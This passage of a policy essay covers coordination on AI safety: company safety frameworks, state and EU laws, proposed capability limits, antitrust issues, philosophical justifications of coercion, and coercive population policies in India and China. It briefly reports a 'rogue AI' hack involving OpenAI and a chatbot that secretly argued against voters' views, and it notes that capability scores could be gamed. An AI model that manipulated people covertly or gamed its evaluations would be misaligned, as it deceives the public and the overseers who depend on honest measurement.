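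| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case but doesn't promise to. If the company means its second promise, it faces an assurance problem like that of the sea wall's builders. Good evidence about its rivals' safeguards could then be enough to secure its cooperation. But Anthropic would need "strong evidence" about every rival, and it can't inspect their laboratories.

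OpenAI made its policy conditional earlier, in April 2025. That revision kept two levels of dangerous capability, moved the risks of AI persuasion to other policies, and allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise said in 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. If each company relaxes its safeguards when a rival does, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

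### What the laws require

California's SB 53 was the first American safety law for the most advanced models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. New York and Illinois followed with laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

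| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | The attorney general, who can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
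| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | The European Commission, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and a short reason within 30 days, as PolicyRisk explains. A company that promises less therefore faces less legal risk. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so missing a goal in its voluntary policy may not break the law.

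New York can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size. If a developer gains 100 million dollars by releasing a model a month early, a fine of 1 million takes away only a hundredth of the gain, even if the state is certain to catch it. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales, or 15 million euros if that is more. For a company with sales of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million, which could make the early release unprofitable.

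The state laws may work better through disclosure than deterrence. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and employees are better placed than any inspector to notice that their company has skipped its own tests. Compulsory disclosure also seems to have helped the 33/50 programme.

California's law didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI, though many people would expect it to. Pho (2026) reports this in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and adds that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls it a mistake. The law probably didn't apply because its thresholds are high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars of damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Reportable incidents include loss of control that causes injury or major property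 damage (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), but an alarming hack can cause neither.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation into an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Misleading the public was illegal long before SB 53, so the lawsuit is not evidence that the new law works.

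It is too early to judge any of these laws by their results. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the EU has had its enforcement powers for only a few months. California's first official annual reports are due from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, points out that California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, and that its choices will affect other governments. Even with several years of data, researchers will struggle to measure the laws' effect on catastrophes, which are rare with or without a law. They could more easily measure whether companies report incidents promptly and keep to their own frameworks.

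### The case for waiting

The paperwork is probably cheap for the companies that the state laws target. In 2025 the policy analyst Will Rinehart used several AI models to estimate the work involved in complying with New York's bill. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. This is weak evidence, but even ten times the higher figure, at 200 dollars an hour, would cost only 5.6 million dollars. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, for whom that would be at most about 1 per cent of revenue.

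A rule that delayed a model or required much stronger security would cost far more. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its AI Act would cost around 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical high-risk product, such as hiring software. That figure is little help here because such products have little in common with a model that takes months to train.

Complying with several sets of rules also costs more than complying with one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued for few additional burdens on today's AI and against a patchwork of fifty state laws. The three state laws overlap heavily, but their deadlines already differ, and a developer that discovers an incident has to work out which laws' definitions the incident meets.

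Opponents of early regulation also worry that it will protect the companies that are already ahead. The revenue threshold reduces that risk, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But a developer's revenue, unlike the size of a power plant, is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, so a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the duties.

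The strongest reason to wait is that nobody has a good measure of danger. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were among the most capable in the world. So a threshold that seemed high in 2025 already misses important models. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, pose serious risks. This lower threshold covers more of the important models, but it will also cover more harmless ones as computing gets cheaper.

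Unreliable measurements are a good argument against writing fixed technical limits into law, but a much weaker one against making companies report incidents and publish their test results, which regulators need to find better measurements. Unreliable measurements count just as much against voluntary limits. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably keep a promise to stop at a threshold if its own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

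### New limits, and who would check them

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to keep people in charge while companies continue to build better AI.

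They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed earlier that month. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 2 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. More capable models usually have lower scores.

Scores from different companies are not directly comparable because they are averaged over tokens, the pieces in which models read text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a sentence, each with 12 units of total uncertainty. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their scores are 1.2 and 0.8 per token, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring uncertainty per letter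 on the same text would avoid this problem.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures, but he doubted that this one could serve as a limit. It depends only on the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes models capable, such as the coding and scientific problem-solving they learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the score, as European carmakers did with their emissions tests, and that a limit would lead AI companies to put more effort into the second stage.

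Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best ones. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress.

Governments also made proposals in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's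 Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Proposal | Who would detect a breach | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Published scores, as in Kaplan's reply | Each company reports its own | Nothing, because publishing a score is not a promise |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Nothing specified, and there is no common risk limit to breach |
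| Manchester Compact | Independent checks, not yet designed | Not yet decided |

An auditor could check OpenAI's limits by running a company's model on a secret text. Finding out whether the company had a better, undisclosed model would be harder and would probably require access to its computing records. Companies may resist, since even publishing a score can help competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that it gives them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan a joint standards body, but Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

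California law can already give a limit some force. A large developer could write the limit into the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, and the attorney general could then sue if the company crossed it. The company could still revise the framework first, but it would have to do so publicly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Competition law

A pact among AI developers to slow down could be illegal. American and European competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or hold back products. In the United States, customers who lose money from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. A safety motive may not make the pact legal. American engineers once had a professional rule against competitive bidding, which they defended on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in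 1978.

Regulators have reason to be suspicious when rivals discuss safety or pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do it. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. A group of AI developers could likewise agree on weak safeguards and call them an industry standard.

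Antitrust law usually allows competitors to share safety research and write open technical standards that nobody has to adopt. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, is for each company to adopt common limits on its own, which is legally safer than signing a contract. But a court might still find an agreement if each company adopts the limits only because the others have assured it that they will too. A developer that avoids such assurances to stay within the law has less reason to trust that its rivals will keep to the limits.

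Governments can exempt a particular safety agreement from competition law, preferably after checking that it doesn't also fix prices or keep out new companies. They can also set the limit themselves by law. Developers then don't need an agreement with one another, because each is obeying the law.

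## When coercion to solve a collective problem is justified

A government that can make every AI developer obey the same limit, or every dye works install a filter, still has to show that it is entitled to do so. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The people it coerces have reason to want the outcome, or a duty to help bring it about.
2. Milder means would fail.
3. The rule shares the burden fairly.
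4. The enforcer has authority to impose the rule, and someone can check how it uses that authority.

The ten-person game with the tripled fund fits these premises about as well as any case could. Selfish players give nothing without a fine, and an equal fine leaves everyone better off, so all ten players could vote for it. Real cases are harder, mainly because people don't all want the same thing.

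### Free riders, doubters and honest objectors

Suppose ten households could build a flood barrier for 100, or 10 each. Nine live on low ground and value the barrier at 30 each. The tenth lives on a hill and values it at 4. A household might refuse to pay for any of three reasons.

| | Value of the barrier | Reason for not paying | Effect of a compulsory 10, compared with no barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
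| Free rider | 30 | Expects the others to pay enough | Gains 20 |
| Doubter | 30 | Would pay if sure that the others would | Gains 20 |
| Honest objector | 4 | Doesn't think the barrier is worth 10 | Loses 6 |

Coercing doubters is the easiest to justify, because they are already willing to pay and the tax assures them that the others will too. Free riders would prefer to keep their 10 while the others pay, but they still prefer a tax on everyone to no barrier at all. In *The Limits of Government* (1991), the philosopher David Schmidtz calls this a benign paternalism, because it gets people something they want. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the book, quotes his remark that everyone may want the government to take everyone's money, even if nobody wants it to take their own.

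This defence doesn't cover the objector, who is worse off with the barrier and the tax than with neither. The other nine are making the objector pay for their project, though they may think it obviously worthwhile because the barrier is worth 274 in total and costs only 100. In Schmidtz's view, showing that forcing the objector to pay is the most efficient way for the nine to get what they want doesn't even begin to justify it.

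If the nine know who the objector is, they can leave that household out, pay about 11 each and still gain 19. They might not need to coerce the free riders either. Schmidtz proposes an assurance contract, under which nobody pays unless enough other people sign. If all nine must sign, even a selfish household has reason to sign, because nobody can gain by staying out. The same was true in the treaty experiment that required all ten players to join. A court may have to enforce the contract, but only against people who agreed to it.

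Checking whether someone dislikes parks is much harder than checking whether they live on a hill. If organisers excuse anyone who claims not to want the good, free riders can pose as objectors. The review points out that this can happen even with a unanimity rule, if people expect the organisers to offer a second contract that leaves out whoever refused the first. Klosko (1992), who also reviewed the book, adds that unanimity gives each person great bargaining power, and that in a large society nobody may be able to tell whether a particular person contributed. Unanimity is also very unlikely in a large group. If one household in a thousand honestly objects, the chance that a town of ten thousand households has no objectors is about 1 in 22,000.

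Schmidtz (1988), in *Public goods and the justification of political authority*, concedes that coercion may be necessary because real problems are messier than the models, but argues that this messiness also makes coercion harder to justify. For example, a government that can't tell objectors from free riders may have to tax both.

The government can reduce the objector's complaint by charging people in proportion to what they gain. It can also point to its other projects. If each of ten projects makes nine households 20 better off and a different household 6 worse off, every household gains 17.4 per project on average. *Public goods and government action* (Anomaly, 2015) describes a similar argument, in which people judge a constitution as a whole instead of each policy made under it. This argument may satisfy the household on the hill, but it won't satisfy a pacifist, who objects to paying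 for the army every year.

### Do people owe something for benefits they didn't ask for?

Some philosophers think people can owe a contribution without having agreed to make one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play in 1964. He required the enterprise to be just and applied the duty to people who had accepted its benefits.

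*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) discusses Robert Nozick's best-known objection at length. In Nozick's example, your neighbours find a public address system and start broadcasting music, news and funny stories. They assign each adult in the neighbourhood one day a year to run it. You sometimes open your window to listen, but when your turn comes, you would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day. Nozick thinks you owe your neighbours nothing, because people can't create a debt just by giving you something and then demanding payment.

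Simmons replies that fair play binds only people who accept benefits, rather than merely receive them. In his example, Jones votes against digging a neighbourhood well and refuses to pay for it, then sneaks out every night to take water. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he made an effort to use it, so he owes a share.

The listener in Nozick's example can avoid the broadcasts only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Simmons calls benefits like this "open", and thinks people accept them only if they take them willingly and knowingly and consider them worth the burdens that come with them. Most benefits a government provides are open, including defence, clean air and the rule of law, and Simmons doubts that most citizens have accepted them in this sense. His reply therefore defends the principle against Nozick's example, but leaves it too narrow to justify most taxes.

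In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) defends a broader version, arguing that some public goods, such as defence and protection from deadly diseases, are so important that we can presume they are worth their cost to nearly everyone. By contrast, a public radio listener may reasonably think the station is worth less than the ten dollars a month it asks for, and could live without it.

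Other recent writers accept that people owe something for public goods but think each person should choose how to repay it. Klosko imagines Alicia, who wants to make films about the army instead of serving in it. He answers that people tend to overrate their own contributions, and that the country could be left undefended if everyone chose for themselves. He thinks citizens should settle such disagreements by voting, since officials can be biased too. If the army needs only half of those eligible, a lottery should decide who serves.

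Klosko's argument works well for households on the flood plain, but less well for the one on the hill. He accepts that people can rebut the presumption that a good is worth its cost to them. Even if the household on the hill owes a share, the unfairness of not contributing doesn't justify force by itself, just as it didn't for the villager who wouldn't help build the tiger fence.

### Harm, freedom and the presumption against coercion

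The owner of a dye works who doesn't care about the river may sincerely object to a law on filters. But this objection is much weaker than the hill household's, because the owner is poisoning other people's water and has a duty to stop.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle explains the difference. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. This clearly permits the law on filters. Mill also thought society could make people do their fair share of the common defence and other joint work it needs. That might include a flood barrier, but hardly a public address system. He didn't think every harm justifies coercion, however. For example, he didn't think society should protect a shopkeeper from losing customers to a better shop.

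Immanuel Kant started from freedom instead of harm. Coercion normally interferes with freedom, but Kant argued in 1797 that it is consistent with freedom when it is a "hindrance to a hindrance", meaning that it stops someone from wrongfully interfering with another person. If someone locks you in a cellar, police who force the door open restore your freedom. The same reasoning supports a filter law if the villagers have a right to clean water. It doesn't support making people pay for fireworks, because someone who declines to pay interferes with nobody. Like the libertarian definition of coercion, Kant's test can be applied only once we know what rights people have.

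The economist Anthony de Jasay thought we should presume that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he derives this presumption from a convention of "live and let live", which lets people do as they like if they do roughly no harm to others. He admitted that this rests on a value judgement, but thought it was far less demanding than the alternatives.

A reader of the Econlib post objected that carbon dioxide emissions harm others. Pierre Lemieux, who wrote the post, asked for a definition of harm that would exclude the distress people feel at opinions or lifestyles they dislike. This is a fair challenge, since a government that counted every annoyance as harm could ban almost anything. But we can see that poisoned water is a harm without a perfect definition, so de Jasay's presumption is much easier to overcome for pollution than for a compulsory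 firework display.

### What a government has to show

Even when most people would benefit, a government may not know how much they want something. Anomaly cites a survey in which some people offered more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together. People can also want things because of false beliefs. For example, some parents opposed vaccination because they thought the measles vaccine caused autism. Anomaly suggests considering what people would want if they were better informed, but recognises that officials could use this approach to justify repressive laws.

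To show that coercion is necessary, a government has to establish that milder means would fail and that coercion would work. It can often test the milder means first, as the researchers in Kyoto did with appeals to save electricity. With a dangerous virus, it may have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, because a failed experiment could start an epidemic. Sometimes it can remove the problem by changing one of its own rules. Anomaly's example is compulsory car insurance, which spreads the cost of theft across all drivers, so each has less reason to lock their car. Letting insurers make drivers pay part of each claim may work better than a new law about locks.

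A good that benefits the world can be unfair to some of the people it harms. Nearly everyone likes the idea of saving African lions, but lions occasionally eat people who live near them. The rest of the world could pay the people who live near lions, or at least pay for their protection.

A majority vote gives a rule some authority but doesn't guarantee that the rule is fair. Nine households could vote to make the tenth pay for the whole barrier. People also need courts where they can challenge a rule and elections where they can remove whoever made it. Anomaly quotes a warning from the economist A. C. Pigou, an early supporter of taxing pollution, that public authorities are prone to ignorance, pressure from special interests and corruption.

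### Hardin's own example

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, used the overgrazed pasture to introduce his main worry, population growth. He argued that parents in a welfare state have too many children because they share the cost with everyone else. He also thought that appeals to conscience would defeat themselves, because people who responded would have fewer children to inherit their conscience. He concluded that people had to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked.

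In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. The next year her government began a mass sterilisation campaign. Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, describe how it worked. The central government gave each state a quota. States could hold back the pay and promotions of employees, including teachers, until they had been sterilised or met their own quotas. People needed a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care, and the police sometimes used violence. Doctors carried out 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million the year before.

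Singh and Vincent found no evidence that the campaign reduced fertility. They also found that after the campaign, murders rose by about 17 per cent and reported rapes by about 33 per cent in districts with more coercion, relative to those with less, and the increases lasted for decades. The government didn't choose districts at random, and some of the rise in rapes may reflect more reporting. Most of the perpetrators were younger than the men the campaign had targeted, so any effect must have worked partly through families and communities.

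The campaign also seems to have damaged trust in medicine. The ministry that ran it started a national vaccination programme soon afterwards, using some of the same health workers. Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, estimates that average exposure to the campaign lowered childhood vaccination decades later by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 32 per cent. Sur's method relies on states closer to Delhi having had more sterilisations, and those states may differ in other ways that affect vaccination. But *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, which uses differences between districts, also found a substantial fall in vaccination and evidence that lost trust was the cause.

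India's campaign met none of the four premises. Many of the men it sterilised had no wish for smaller families and no clear duty to have them, and the operations don't seem to have lowered fertility. The burden fell heavily on people who depended on the state for food or wages and couldn't safely challenge officials. Hardin had required the majority to agree, but Indian voters voted the government out in March 1977. India then moved towards voluntary family planning. However, Millennium Post's *India confronts its mass sterilisation past and potential of demographic future* reports that women now undergo most sterilisations and some states have proposed limiting benefits to families with two children.

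China is a harder case because its policies did reduce births. From the early 1970s the government pressed people to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer of them. *The Limits and Consequences of Population Policy* (Babiarz, Ma and colleagues, 2018) estimates that this campaign lowered fertility by 0.88 births per woman, or 27 per cent of China's modern fertility decline. Fertility had already fallen by more than half when the one-child policy began around 1980.

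The one-child policy was stricter for the Han majority than for ethnic minorities, so researchers can compare the two groups. According to *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, about 67 per cent of Han women in the 1990 census had a second child, compared with 78 per cent of similar minority women. That gap accounts for about 38 per cent of the fall in fertility during the 1980s, so most of the decline apparently had other causes. Fertility also fell steeply in South Korea and Thailand without a one-child limit. The Chinese government credits its population policies with preventing 400 million births, but demographers still dispute that figure.

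The policy did prevent some births, but it seriously harmed Chinese families in doing so. Officials imposed large fines and sometimes forced women to have abortions or sterilisations. Girls suffered too, because many parents who could have only one or two children wanted a son. Babiarz and colleagues found that even the earlier campaign doubled the use of son-favouring strategies, such as having children until a boy was born.

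The Chinese government punished second births in the 1980s but has since changed its view of the collective problem. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) traces its shift from limiting births to encouraging them, now that fertility is extremely low. Hardin treated each extra child as a burden on everyone else, but children also grow up to work, pay taxes and look after the old.

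A government that has limited births can't easily raise them again by lifting the limit. VoxChina's *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline* reports that only about 11 per cent of women want three or more children, so raising the limit to two removed the restriction for most women without changing how many children they wanted. Women also want fewer children in places where fertility fell more in the past. The difference is small, about 0.05 of a child for a typical difference between places in that decline, and may partly have other causes. Still, when coercion has effects this hard to reverse, a government needs much stronger evidence that it is necessary than it would for a parking fine.

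### When doing nothing also wrongs people

Suppose a dye works pollutes the river that two hundred villagers drink from, costing them 5 each, or 1,000 in total, and a filter would cost the works 600. If the government refuses to coerce the owner, the villagers lose 1,000 without their consent. Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, so we might still blame the government less than the owner. But if the police would arrest villagers for blocking the waste pipe, the government is doing more than allowing the harm, because it is using force to protect the owner's property while the owner pollutes the river.

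Persuasion can wrong people too. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states, for example by getting the person to believe something false or feel guilt they have no reason to feel. An energy company doesn't manipulate customers by sending letters that truthfully compare their electricity use with their neighbours', even if the letters embarrass them, but it would if it invented the figures.

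Manipulation can even solve a collective problem. In the sea-wall game, an organiser could tell each of the ten players that the other nine had already promised to give everything. If they all believed it, they would build the wall and each end with 30. But the organiser would have put everyone's 10 units at risk by hiding the chance that others would hold back. A fine would at least have been open, so players could have argued or voted against it.

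Coercion and manipulation can also occur together. Indian officials misled people about sterilisation and also threatened them, and Sur links that history to later rumours that vaccines cause infertility. Manipulation can be wrong even when it fails. The chatbot that quietly argued against voters' opinions for eight weeks barely changed those opinions, but a government that secretly did this to its citizens would still wrong them. So a government can't assume that persuasion is always milder than coercion, since a small, public fine may treat people with more respect than a dishonest campaign.

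### An enforced halt to advanced AI

Suppose governments banned the training of AI models above a certain level and punished anyone who continued. A developer who objected because they honestly thought the risk was acceptable would be in the same position as the owner of the dye works, since they would be endangering other people. Someone with an incurable disease has a better objection, because they endanger nobody and might prefer a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe to losing a 10 per cent chance that AI will find a cure. For such patients, the ban would be a real sacrifice for other people's safety.

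Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains how a halt might work. Governments would monitor powerful chips and refuse to export them to countries that didn't take part. The halt would become harder to enforce over time, because developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing power and computers keep improving. If a banned model needs a thousand times more computing power than a laptop has, and the gap halves every year, then after about ten years a laptop could train it.

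Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite halt to AI development would either collapse or need increasingly harsh enforcement, and that it probably couldn't last without a global police state. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress research papers. That would threaten the freedom of billions of people who have never trained a model, and nobody could easily check an enforcer with that much power.

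Another participant, David Manheim, replied that most treaties do some good even if they don't fully succeed, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also thinks a treaty would be more likely to fail than to lead to dictatorship, because voters would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops. That makes tyranny less likely, but also means a halt would probably last only a limited time.

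Supporters of a halt can also reply that unchecked development imposes a risk on everyone, including people who never agreed to it and have nowhere else to go. Mill thought that a definite risk of harm to others, and not only harm itself, could justify coercion. The case for acting beforehand is stronger because, as with the virus laboratories, nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe afterwards. But a halt has risks too. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of disaster or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent. These are one writer's guesses, but they would support a short pause to improve safety much better than a permanent ban.

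A temporary halt that covered only the largest data centres would be easier to justify, because inspectors could leave ordinary computers alone and the halt would lapse unless governments renewed it. Countries that refused to join could still take the lead, and Barnett warned that temporary bans sometimes become permanent. Governments would also need evidence that the halt would reduce the danger. Manheim concluded that the debaters disagreed mostly about what would happen, and much less about values.

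Authority would remain a problem even for a short halt. Countries that signed a treaty could enforce it at home under their own laws, but they would have no authority over a developer in a country that refused to sign. They might claim a right to defend themselves, as the villagers might if they blocked the waste pipe. But the villagers can show that the water is poisoned, while a government that attacked a foreign data centre would risk war over a danger that experts still disagree about.
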